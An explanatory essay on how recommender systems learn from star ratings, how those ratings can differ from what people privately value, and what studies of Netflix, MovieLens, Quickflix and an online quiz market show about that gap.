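# Ratings as a Stand-in for What People Want: The Gap Between Public Reviews and Private Preferences in Recommender Systems

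## What does a recommender learn from ratings?

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) lists job openings, news articles, songs, videos and films among the things these systems commonly recommend. Many of them work from ratings, the scores (often one to five stars) that people give to things they have watched, bought or visited. A rating is public if other users, or the person or firm being rated, can see it. The rater's private utility is what the item was worth to them in their own judgement, whether or not they ever report it. The two can differ. A diner may give four stars to a dull meal because the owner will read the review, and a platform that takes the rating at face value will recommend more dull meals to the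 diner. The gap is the difference between public rating and private utility when both are expressed on the same scale.

### Filling in a blank by hand

Suppose four people have rated five films, with a few scores missing.

| | Courtroom drama | Space adventure | Romantic comedy | War documentary | Horror film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
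| Dev | 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 4 |

A recommender can predict Ana's rating of the horror film by finding the person whose past ratings are closest to hers. Ana and Ben have four films in common, and their scores differ by 0, 1, 0 and 0 stars, an average of 0.25. Her scores differ from Dev's by an average of 1.67 stars and from Chloe's by 2, over three shared films each. Ben is the closest, and he gave the horror film 2 stars. Ana rated their shared films 0.25 stars higher than he did on average, so the recommender predicts that she would give the horror film about 2.25.

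This is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of people who rated other items similarly. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) calls the version above a neighbourhood method. A working system would usually draw on many neighbours. It can also compare films instead of people. The neighbours of *Saving Private Ryan* might then be war films, Spielberg films and Tom Hanks films, because the same people tend to rate them alike. Neither approach needs descriptions of the films, so nobody had to label one of the five as a horror film. However, the system can't make predictions for a new film or a new member with no ratings yet.

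The horror film's three ratings average 3.67, but that average is a poor guide for Ana because it includes Chloe and Dev, whose ratings are not much like hers. The personal prediction gives their ratings less weight, so collaborative filtering does account for differences in taste.

Suppose the war documentary bored Ana, but she gave it 5 because it was a worthy film and her friends could see her page. Her honest score would have been 2. With a 2 in her row, her average difference from Ben rises to 1 star and her difference from Dev falls to 0.67, so Dev becomes her nearest neighbour and the prediction for the horror film rises to 4. Her inflated rating had lowered that prediction to 2.25, and nobody could have detected this from the table. The effect is exaggerated because the example has only four people. For somebody with two hundred ratings, one inflated score would barely change the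 predictions, though a habit of marking up every worthy film would not be diluted in the same way.

### The standard formula

Comparing rows gets clumsy when the table has hundreds of thousands of them and most cells are empty. Matrix factorisation replaces the comparison with a formula. It gives every person and every film a short list of numbers and predicts the rating of person $u$ for item $i$ as

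$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far this person's ratings tend to be above or below that mean, and $b_i$ is the same for this item's ratings. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the overall mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above it, and Joe, a critical rater, tends to rate 0.3 stars below it, so the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 stars.

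The last term represents personal taste. The list $q_i$ places the film on a number of dimensions, $p_u$ records how much the person likes films that are high on each, and the dot multiplies the two lists position by position and sums the results. With two dimensions, roughly seriousness and spectacle, *Titanic* might be at (0.5, 1.0) and Joe at (0.4, −0.6). The taste term is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 3.5. Real models use more dimensions (Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100), and nobody chooses or labels them. In Netflix ratings, the strongest dimension ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious stories with strong female leads. Other dimensions may be impossible to interpret.

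The numbers come from training. The program starts with rough values, takes a known rating, computes its prediction, and nudges the person's and the film's numbers in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it moves to the next rating, and it goes through the whole set many times. The quantity it is driving down is

$$\sum_{\text{known } (u,i)} (r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)$$

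The training objective has two parts. The first is the squared error, which counts a two-star miss four times as much as a one-star miss. The second is a penalty on large parameter values, which keeps the model from inferring too much about a person from their first five ratings.

The builders test the finished model on ratings they kept out of training. They square each prediction's error, average the squares and take the square root to get the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is lower for better predictions. For example, four predictions that miss by 0, 1, 1 and 2 stars have a mean squared error of 1.5 and an RMSE of about 1.22 stars.

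It matters what this procedure converges on. The guess that minimises expected squared error is the average rating the person would give in such a case. Write $R$ for the public rating and $U$ for private utility, so that $R = U + \text{gap}$. The best possible prediction is then

$$E[R \mid \text{data}] = E[U \mid \text{data}] + E[\text{gap} \mid \text{data}]$$

More ratings of the same kind and better models help the system predict ratings more accurately, but they don't remove the gap between those ratings and what people want. RMSE doesn't reveal this gap because the test ratings contain it too. If Ana consistently gives 5 stars to worthy documentaries that are worth only 2 to her, a model that predicts 5 for the next one is scored as correct.

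The method can account for some distortions in ratings. Koren and colleagues let $b_u$ change over time, since a person who used to give an average film 4 stars may now give it 3. They also show how to give less weight to doubtful ratings, such as those swayed by heavy advertising or planted by hostile users. But weighting only helps if someone can tell which ratings to doubt, and a 5 given out of politeness looks the same in the log as an honest one.

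### Three uses of one rating

A platform can use Ana's rating in three ways. It can include the rating in an average shown to everyone, use it as training data for personal predictions, and sort the films she hasn't seen by predicted rating, highest first. The same misreport does different damage in each case. The table assumes the model has plenty of ratings to learn from.

| Misreport | Average shown to everyone | Ana's predicted ratings | Order of Ana's list |
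|---|---|---|---|
| Ana scores every film a star too high | Rises slightly for films she rated | All about a star too high | Unchanged |
| Everyone scores documentaries a star too high | A star too high for documentaries | Documentaries about a star too high | Documentaries move up |
| Only Ana scores documentaries a star too high | Hardly moves | Documentaries up to a star too high | Documentaries move up |

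Rating every film generously doesn't change the order of her list, because $b_u$ adds the same amount to each film. Misreports that favour some kinds of item over others can change it. They end up in $b_i$ if everyone shares them, and in the taste term if they are peculiar to one person, where the model can't distinguish them from preferences. In the last row, the public average is barely distorted but the personal prediction is wrong, so personalising can make recommendations worse for a person whose ratings misstate their own taste.

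A low RMSE across the whole catalogue is also weak evidence that a model ranks the few films at the top correctly. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested ranking on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that had asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. The main sample is 551 of these guesses from 277 members, each followed at least a day later by a real rating. Among films that the site's own recommender had placed in a member's top hundred, its predictions put pairs of later ratings in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the members' own guesses and 50% for chance. Over the whole sample, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, against 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained, including matrix factorisation.

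The sample was small and included only people willing to answer a prompt. The trained recommenders were also much better than the live one at ordering films. They scored 64% to 67% over the whole sample, against 72% for the members, and that gap could be due to chance. Still, people seem to know things about their reaction to a specific film that the rating log lacks. It is less clear what exactly they know, because the test measured success against a later rating. Members who know their own rating habits would do well on it even where those habits differ from what they enjoy.

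### The Netflix Prize

The contest that made RMSE famous began in October 2006, when Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 members. Even so, 98.8% of the possible ratings were missing. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives the scores. Predicting each film's average for everybody produced an RMSE of about 1.05 stars. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, reached 0.9525 on the test data, and the company offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement, to 0.8572 or lower. In July 2009 a team named BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, scored 0.8567. A rival team tied with it to four decimal places but lost because it submitted its entry about twenty minutes later.

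The winning entry's typical error was a little under a fifth smaller than the error from simply predicting each film's average rating. Feuerverger and colleagues think the data doesn't allow much more improvement because people rate too inconsistently. They mention in a footnote that members could rate a film they had rented without watching it.

Netflix described the problem as one of "accurately predicting movie enjoyment" when it announced the winner, but the contest measured how accurately contestants predicted ratings. The company planned a sequel about members who seldom or never rate, in which contestants would have had to rely on demographic and behavioural data. It cancelled the sequel after researchers argued that individuals might be identifiable in the supposedly anonymous records.

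### From stars to thumbs

In spring 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributes the change to confusion. Star ratings on shopping and review sites feed a public average, and many members assumed that Netflix's did too, when they were meant to personalise suggestions. A member who believes that a score will count towards a public verdict has some reason to score like a critic, even if only the platform sees it. The thumbs had a plainer meaning, since members use a thumbs-up to ask for more like a title and a thumbs-down to stop Netflix suggesting it. Netflix kept using the old star ratings as data.

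Todd Yellin, a product executive at Netflix, gave reporters a second reason. Members rated prestige documentaries highly and marked down popular romantic comedies and action films, according to The Fader's *Netflix Has Scrapped Its Star Ratings System* (2017). Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports that he described a big disconnect between those ratings and what people watched. This pattern is equally consistent with people rating for show and with people honestly admiring documentaries but wanting something lighter on a weeknight.

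*Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reported that the company had tried thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016 and collected 200% more ratings. More ratings help a system that is short of data, but the increase does not show that each rating reflects the member's taste more accurately, and a thumb carries less detail than a five-star scale.

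### Ratings on large platforms in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recommenders no longer rely mainly on predicted star ratings. Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix said in an interview excerpted on downes.ca that tests had found these predictions less useful than records of what people play. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a system predicts several behaviours for each item (a click, the viewing time, a thumbs-up), multiplies each prediction by a weight and ranks items by the total. An explicit rating is one term in that sum. YouTube lists likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its main signals, but its homepage relies chiefly on watch history. Netflix uses thumbs as one input among many when predicting what a member is most likely to watch.

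Each rating is still highly valuable as data, though. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that takes a member's history as text and scores the whole catalogue with a large language model. Because space in that text is scarce, the engineers keep thumbs-up events and long plays in full detail, compress binge-watching, and drop very short plays. Their stated objective is long-term member utility, which they define as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. In a large live test, the new ranker beat Netflix's production ranker.

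Some platforms now collect private feedback, meaning scores that only the platform can see. Facebook asks a random share of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how engineers train a small model on the answers and use its predictions to help rank every video. When Meta's earlier rules marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly combines plentiful behaviour data with a few questionnaire answers, which it treats as true satisfaction. The answers are few because most people ignore the question. MovieLens members left 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts unanswered.

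## What does it mean to say that someone "actually wants" an item?

Private utility depends on a person's own judgement, which can change between the day they add a film to a list and the morning after they watch it. "What Ana wants" could mean what she expects to enjoy, what she chooses, what she enjoys at the time, or what she endorses after thinking it over.

Psychologists and economists have names for most of these. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) uses "predicted utility" for a belief about how much one will enjoy something, and "decision utility" for the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which an observer has to infer from the choice. "Experienced utility" is the pleasure or displeasure itself. The paper illustrates the difference between the last two with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets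 the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and anyone who inferred his welfare from his choices would conclude that they were equally good for him.

Kahneman and his co-authors don't include endorsement on reflection in their list. They limit their theory to cases where somebody has already decided that enjoyment is the right standard, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

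### One evening, four answers

Suppose that on Sunday Ana saves two films for Thursday evening, a documentary about a famine and a light comedy. She expects to enjoy the documentary slightly more. On Thursday she comes home tired and plays the comedy. A week later, just as tired, she watches the documentary. On both evenings she records her enjoyment on a scale of 1 to 5 every twenty minutes. Later, a friend asks which film she is gladder to have watched.

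| Meaning of "wants" | Documentary | Light comedy | Which comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to enjoy (Sunday's forecast) | 4 | 3.5 | Documentary |
| Chooses (first Thursday, 9 p.m.) | Leaves it | Plays it | Comedy |
| Enjoys while watching | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 (mean 3.0) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 (mean 3.6) | Comedy |
| Endorses on reflection | Glad she saw it | Pleasant, no more | Documentary |

A recommender working as designed would offer her more comedies if it learned from her choices, and more documentaries if it learned from her answer to the friend.

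A rating doesn't belong in any of these rows, because Ana gives it afterwards, from memory. Kahneman and colleagues report that people's overall verdict on an episode follows the mean of its most intense moment and its last one, not the average of all its moments. That mean is 5 for the documentary and 3 for the comedy, so Ana would remember the documentary as much better, even though she enjoyed it less.

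Part of their evidence is an experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman with sixteen film clips, half pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then gave each clip an overall score. The peak-and-end average had a mean correlation of 0.77 with the scores for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, the clip's length had almost no relation to the score.

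If the same held for feature films, a three-hour film and a ninety-minute film with equally good best scenes and endings would get the same rating, even if the longer one gave twice as much pleasure in total. It may not hold, since the clips had no plots and people can reasonably judge a story by how it ends.

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) compared how 41 students expected to feel on a holiday, how they felt during it and how they remembered it. Handheld computers prompted the students for a report seven times a day during the holiday. Their forecasts and memories were both rosier than these reports, but also contained more unpleasant emotion, perhaps because people forget how much of a holiday is neutral. Five weeks after the break, the students said whether they would take the same trip again. Only memory predicted their answers directly once the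 analysis accounted for forecasts and experience. The sample is small, and the students gave their final account of the trip only about a week before they were asked about repeating it, which could have made the two answers more consistent. Still, the study suggests that ratings, which also come from memory, could be good data on what people will choose next but poorer data on what they enjoy.

Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, propose that people's expectations, choices and memories tend to be consistent with one another, and that this consistency hides the lessons of experience. The same consistency may have affected the MovieLens test by Chen and colleagues, in which members' guesses about unseen films matched their later ratings better than the site's predictions did. Because a member believes that she loves documentaries, she may forecast a high score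 and later remember a good evening. The match would then be weak evidence of how she felt during the film.

### Choosing for later and choosing for now

If Ana had been forced to commit on Sunday, she would probably have picked the documentary. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for this kind of switch in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. Each customer kept an ordered queue of films, and when a disc came back, the company posted the next one. Customers were therefore choosing for some future evening when they ordered the queue, but for that night when they picked a disc off the shelf. The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

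The researchers needed to know which films people feel they should watch, for some long-term benefit, and which they simply want to watch. They paid 145 American volunteers to score a sample of films from 1 to 7 on each quality, and subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. Five hundred of those films were in the Quickflix catalogue, and the researchers used their genre, age, classification and similar details to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in it. The estimates are rough, since these details accounted for 44% of the variation among the 500. Each film also gets the same score for every customer, so a war documentary scores the same for a renter who loves the genre as for one who is watching it for homework.

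Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation its score moved towards "should". This compares rentals by the same person, so the difference isn't simply due to slow customers choosing more serious films. At the extremes of the scale, the estimates imply that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs where the first leaned more towards "should", and in 11.3% where the second did.

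These effects are small. The average rental lasted 12 days, so 2% is about six hours. The reversal figures probably understate the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and could not reverse the order. The genre results are more mixed than the title suggests. With other features of the film held constant, foreign films stayed out about 5% longer, but documentaries stayed out only about 1% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

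Milkman and colleagues attribute the pattern to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is enjoyable right now. They consider two other explanations. The first is that customers keep serious films because they love them, but customers rented serious films slightly less often than others, and the result held after controlling for popularity. The second is that customers sensibly keep a serious film on hand until they are in the right mood. The researchers argue that people would not unlearn a sensible habit, yet the delay shrank as customers gained experience, by more than a third for each standard deviation of additional rentals. This argument is weaker, because experienced renters may also have become better at predicting their moods, and the corresponding test on reversals was not statistically significant. In a survey of 121 people who had returned such films out of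 order, 64.5% said the lighter film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood.

The records support the narrower claim that people lean more towards serious films when choosing for later than when choosing for now, but they can't show which choice was the mistake. If a customer queues a documentary on Sunday and still hasn't watched it on Thursday, she may be weak-willed, or she may have misjudged on Sunday how she likes to spend her evenings.

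What people choose also depends on what they are shown. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the viewing of two million American Netflix members, separating each member's own preference for a title from the boost that a recommendation gives it. It estimates that recommending a title to an average member triples the chance of them watching it. A member's viewing history therefore reflects what the homepage recommended as well as what the member prefers.

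### Should a platform serve considered preferences?

Some people want recommenders to aim for the last row of Ana's table. Vendrov and Nixon argued for this in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019. They wrote that the largest platforms optimise measures such as clicks and time spent, which are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They wanted systems to give more weight to a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the person would want with more information and more time to deliberate. In one of their examples, a platform sends each user a monthly summary of how they divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user sets an ideal division, and the recommender steers towards it.

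Ted Sanders, who was working on Netflix's recommender, replied that he did not know what it meant for a recommender to be aligned with users' interests, or how anyone would measure it. He wrote that people would rather have Netflix's recommendations than a random selection, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned. In a second comment, he agreed that people say they prefer uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime, but added that few members rate anything and that controls often fail because nobody uses them. He asked whether people's true preference would be not to subscribe if serving their stated preferences made more of them cancel. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than hours viewed, so in theory it is misaligned with what people want only if their own spending is also misaligned with what they want.

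One commenter doubted that users always prefer the recommendations to random ones. This person had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which led them to watch more than they wanted, and suggested a minimal standard that a system is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. The standard is useful because a platform could test it by removing the recommender for a random group of users. The test would still need a measure of "better off", which Sanders had asked for. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16%. That supports Sanders if people who watch more are better off, but the commenter's complaint was that they might not be. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

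Another reply came closer to a method by proposing to give less weight to ratings from late in a viewing session, when people may be drifting. It also suggested asking members in a survey whether Netflix improves their lives and comparing their answers with their use of autoplay. A company could run these tests to find out whether momentary and considered judgements differ, but it would still have to decide which to serve when they do. Survey answers are also self-reports, in which people may flatter themselves.

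Another suggestion was for small representative panels of the public to deliberate about what recommenders should aim for. These panels could settle general rules, such as how to treat divisive news, but they can't find out whether Ana was glad to have seen the documentary.

A commenter in the thread named Rohin criticised the case for considered judgement, objecting first that the post gave little evidence of any harm from recommenders. Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific harms was weak, and the post now carries a note saying so. He maintained that optimising for users' "deliberative retrospective judgment" would be good in most circumstances anyway. Rohin replied with three ways it could go wrong. A platform can collect only so many careful judgements, so a model trained on them might make terrible guesses about unfamiliar content. The people who supply them might be unlike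 everyone else, and the system would then fail users who wanted mindless fun. Or people might be bad at such judgements, reject every unvirtuous pleasure and find that they no longer liked the service. This last worry seems the most serious in Ana's case. Her answer to the friend may have been a performance, and asking her to reflect in private would not fully remove it if she was also performing for herself.

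None of these replies addresses Sanders's best argument, which is about subscriptions. He was right about the company's practice. *The Netflix recommender system* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes testing changes by their effect on member retention and medium-term engagement. A decision to keep paying also has an advantage over a click, because it can reflect enjoyment, memory and second thoughts together.

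Retention is a very coarse signal, however. Suppose Ana pays $15 a month and the current recommendations make the service worth $25 to her. Better ones would make it worth $40, but she would subscribe either way, so retention doesn't reflect the difference. It reflects only the choices of people who are close to leaving or joining. In a later essay, which Rosano quotes in *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, Vendrov made the related point that a company with a billion users concentrates on the next one it might lose or gain. What people spend money on can also differ from what they want. Milkman and colleagues cite research on gyms in which present bias explained why people bought flat-fee memberships when paying per visit would have cost them less, and Netflix also charges a flat fee. The argument also doesn't cover free platforms funded by advertising. Subscriptions are decent evidence that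 the whole service is worth its price to those who keep paying, but they don't show whether a recommender should rank a documentary or a comedy first.

By definition, a person's own judgement determines private utility, so Ana decides how much weight to give enjoyment. If the documentary bored her, it was still worth more to her than her notes from the evening suggest if she values knowing about the famine, but not if she only liked being seen as someone who watches such films. A rough test is whether she would still be glad of the evening if nobody else ever learned of it. Forecasts, choices, momentary reports and later endorsements are all evidence about private utility, but none of them is private utility itself. Anyone who measures the gap therefore has to say which type of evidence they used, at least for films like the documentary, where the different types conflict.

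### The parts of a rating

Once $U$ has a meaning, the ways in which a public rating departs from it can be separated. For person $u$ and item $i$,

$$R_{ui} = f_u(U_{ui}) + A_{ui} + D_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

and the platform observes $R_{ui}$ only if the person chooses to rate. The function $f_u$ is the person's use of the scale, which turns a given amount of private utility into a number of stars. $A$ is the audience effect, the change that comes from knowing who will see the rating. $D$ is the effect of what the screen displayed, such as an average score, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the part that would come out differently if the same person rated the same item again. The gap is everything on the right-hand side minus $U$ itself.

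For example, Ben gave the courtroom drama 5 stars. It may have been worth 3 to him. He marks generously, so a 3 becomes 3.5, his friends' being able to see the score adds 1, and a displayed average of 4.8 adds another 0.5. Or the film may have been worth 5 to him and nothing else was going on. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence in which one part changes while the others stay fixed. (Adding the parts up is itself a simplification. Someone who loved a film has no room on a five-star scale for a flattering extra star.)

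To study how people use the rating scale, a researcher can ask them to rank films as well as score them, because Ben's generosity with stars doesn't affect his ranking. Comparing generosity between people is harder. If everyone scores the same films and Ben's scores are higher, he may score more generously or he may have enjoyed the films more, so the researcher has to assume something about how much each person valued them. People also interpret stars differently. Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good* described the 2017 change to thumbs as a move from judging a film's quality to saying whether one liked it. If Ben uses stars to judge quality, his score doesn't depend on $U$ alone. A researcher could test how much this matters by randomly asking some people "How good was it?" and others "How much did you like it?"

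To isolate the audience effect, a researcher needs to randomly tell some raters that others will see their score and tell the rest that only the platform will. If everything else is equal, the difference between the two groups' average scores is the average audience effect. The researcher should reveal the condition only after people have agreed to rate. Otherwise the prospect of an audience may change who answers, and the comparison will mix that change with the audience effect. Private feedback collected this way is still not $U$, because it includes the effects of scale use and display, as well as noise.

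To measure the display effect, the platform can randomly vary or hide the average or the suggested score. A high average shown before the film may raise expectations and so change $U$, how much the person enjoys it, while the same number shown afterwards, beside the empty stars, can affect only the report. Zielnicki and colleagues studied viewing in a similar way, using variation in what Netflix's system happened to recommend to similar members. They then checked their model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

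Noise is the easiest part to estimate, by asking the same people to rate the same items twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1 - R_2) = 2\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

so if the differences have a standard deviation of 1 star, the noise in a single rating has one of about 0.7. People who remember their first answer will repeat it and make the noise look too small, while people whose opinion has changed will make it look too large. Repetition can't detect the other distortions. If Ben adds a star for his friends on both occasions, it cancels out of the difference.

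Studying how people choose whether to rate requires ratings from people who would not have given one, which ordinary logs can't provide. A platform could pick people and items at random, pay for ratings, and compare them with the unprompted ones. If people bored by a film tend not to rate it, the missing ratings will be lower than the ones in the log. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because whether they are missing depends on what they would have been. The average of the logged ratings would then be too high even if every rating were honest.

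## When tastes differ, how much do other people's ratings tell one person?

If every member of a site rates every film honestly and uses the stars in the same way, public ratings equal private utility and the gap is zero. The average score can still be a bad guide for one person, because people like different things. For example, a site might have two films and two equally large groups of members with opposite tastes in horror.

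| | Worth to group A | Worth to group B | Average shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Family drama | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If everyone goes by the averages, they all watch the drama. That suits group B, but group A misses the horror film, which they would rate 5. The horror film's average of 3.0 makes it look mediocre to both groups, although nobody in either would rate it 3. More ratings won't help, because the average would still be 3.0. A bar chart of the scores would show that the film is divisive, but readers would still have to work out whether they would like it.

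How much this matters depends on how far people agree. Split the value of item $i$ to person $u$ into a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal:

$$U_{ui} = s_i + t_{ui}$$

Let $w$ be the fraction of the variation in $U$ that comes from the shared part. If ratings are sincere and one person's tastes are unrelated to the next person's, the correlation between one person's own values and the average of $n$ other people's ratings is

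$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w + (1-w)/n}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{w}$ as $n$ grows.

| Shared fraction $w$ | One other rater | Ten | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Averaging ten people's ratings gives most of the accuracy that averaging any number of ratings could give in predicting one person's rating, and that limit depends only on how much people agree. The average supplies the item term $b_i$ in the matrix factorisation formula but leaves out the taste term.

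Economists who study ratings have often assumed that $w$ is 1, so that some products are simply better than others. *A Theory of Recommendations* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2024) drops that assumption and points out that even a well-meant recommendation from someone with nothing to gain may reflect the recommender's own preferences, so a person who takes it at face value may choose badly.

### A market with two kinds of buyer

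Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, set up two kinds of small online markets, one where everyone should prefer the same product and one where the two halves of the market should prefer different products. They recruited 2,279 people, all under 30 or over 50, through Prolific, a site where people do short paid tasks.

Each participant started with £2.50. They could keep it and count zeros in a grid, or pay £1.70 to take one of two quizzes about public figures and fictional characters. The names, Quiz Blue and Quiz Yellow, gave no clue to the content. Each quiz had ten questions, with 11 seconds per question, and paid £0.45 per correct answer, so buyers finished with between £0.80 and £5.30. Afterwards, buyers could rate their quiz from one to five stars. The researchers knew how much each buyer earned from the quiz, and those earnings stand in for private utility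 here, though they leave out any fun people had.

In the shared-taste condition, one quiz was easier for everybody. People in a pretest averaged £3.90 on the easy quiz and £2.40 on the hard one. In the divided-taste condition, each quiz suited one age group. Older people averaged £4.00 on the quiz that suited them and £2.38 on the other, and younger people averaged £3.89 on theirs and £2.46 on the other.

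In each condition, 199 people chose without seeing any ratings. Another 420 entered one at a time, in 14 separate markets, each with 15 younger and 15 older people in random order. They saw each quiz's average rating so far and how many people had rated it. The pre-registered test compared the last 15 people in each market, who saw the most ratings, with the people who saw none. The researchers also tried three alternatives to the plain average in markets where tastes were divided.

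| What participants saw | Change in earnings | Change in share of buyers choosing the better quiz for them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tastes: average rating | +£0.43 | +42 points |
| Divided tastes: average rating | −£0.04 (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
| Divided tastes: separate averages by age group | +£0.35 | +19 points |
| Divided tastes: average, hidden until a quiz had five ratings | −£0.05 (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |
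| Divided tastes: a personal recommendation | +£0.31 | +43 points |

When participants had shared tastes, ratings raised earnings by 14%, almost entirely because people switched to the easier quiz. When tastes were divided, ratings did not raise the average participant's earnings. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of £0.29, so it would very probably have detected a gain as large as the one under shared tastes.

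Insincere or missing ratings can't explain the difference. Almost all buyers (97%) left a rating, and each extra pound they earned added about half a star to it. Younger people gave somewhat lower scores for the same earnings, so people did not all use the scale identically. Participants also read the ratings sensibly, with 70.5% of buyers choosing the higher-rated quiz when both had ratings. Buyers who went against the ratings earned much less than those who followed them in shared-taste markets, but there was no detectable difference in divided-taste markets.

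The 14% figure is partly due to luck. Two thirds of the buyers who saw no ratings chose Blue, apparently just for its colour, and Blue happened to be the hard quiz in the shared-taste markets. So buyers there chose unusually badly without ratings, and ratings would presumably have helped less if the colours had been swapped. Still, the same preference for Blue would have put roughly half the buyers in the divided-taste markets on the wrong quiz, so there was plenty of room for ratings to improve choices there too.

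### Who gained when the ratings leaned one way

Ratings can affect two groups' earnings differently even when the average effect is zero. For each late entrant to a divided-taste market, Bohren and colleagues subtracted the displayed rating of the older people's quiz from that of the younger people's quiz. When this difference was one star higher, younger participants earned £0.77 more and older participants earned £0.19 less. The older participants' loss could be chance, but the £0.96 difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The same one-star shift made younger participants 52 percentage points more likely to pick their own group's quiz and older participants 27 points less likely to pick theirs, though the second figure was only marginally significant.

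This analysis was not pre-registered and covers 207 people. It is good evidence that younger people gained when the ratings leaned toward their tastes, and weaker evidence that older people were worse off as a result. The lean came partly from who happened to arrive first. In markets with more younger people in the first half, people in the second half bought more of the younger people's quiz. Every market had 15 people from each age group, so the second half of those markets had more older people, whose tastes should have pushed sales the other way.

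### Ratings from people of the same type

Showing separate averages for the under-30s and the over-50s turns one divided market into two markets with shared tastes. The last 15 participants in each market then earned 13% more than their counterparts who saw the pooled average. The benefit went mainly to people who used the information. Among buyers who saw a clear difference between the two quizzes in their own age group's ratings, 66% followed it and earned £4.09 on average, while the others earned £2.73. (Followers may have been better at quizzes in the first place.)

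Splitting the ratings also leaves each person with fewer relevant ones, which could slow learning. Bohren and colleagues argue that it did not, because late participants in the markets with split ratings earned 18% more than people in the shared-taste markets who had seen a similar number of relevant ratings. They suggest that people find ratings from their own group more credible. That may be right, but the comparison is unreliable because the shared-taste markets started from the unlucky preference for Blue.

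The personal recommendation came from a simple statistical model. Using data from participants who had seen no ratings, the researchers estimated how age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk predicted earnings on each quiz. They then told 201 new participants which quiz to buy, without showing them any ratings. In practice, the model recommended the quiz for each person's own age group, and 91% of buyers chose it. The share was 25 percentage points lower among buyers who had filtered ratings instead.

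However, earnings were no higher than with filtered ratings, because buyers on the right quiz earned about £0.40 less. Bohren and colleagues suspect that the recommendation led some people to buy a quiz when they would have been better off counting zeros. The model had been trained only on people who chose to buy, and its output never included a recommendation against buying. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, since the participants who had seemed least likely to buy did not earn significantly less than other buyers on the right quiz.

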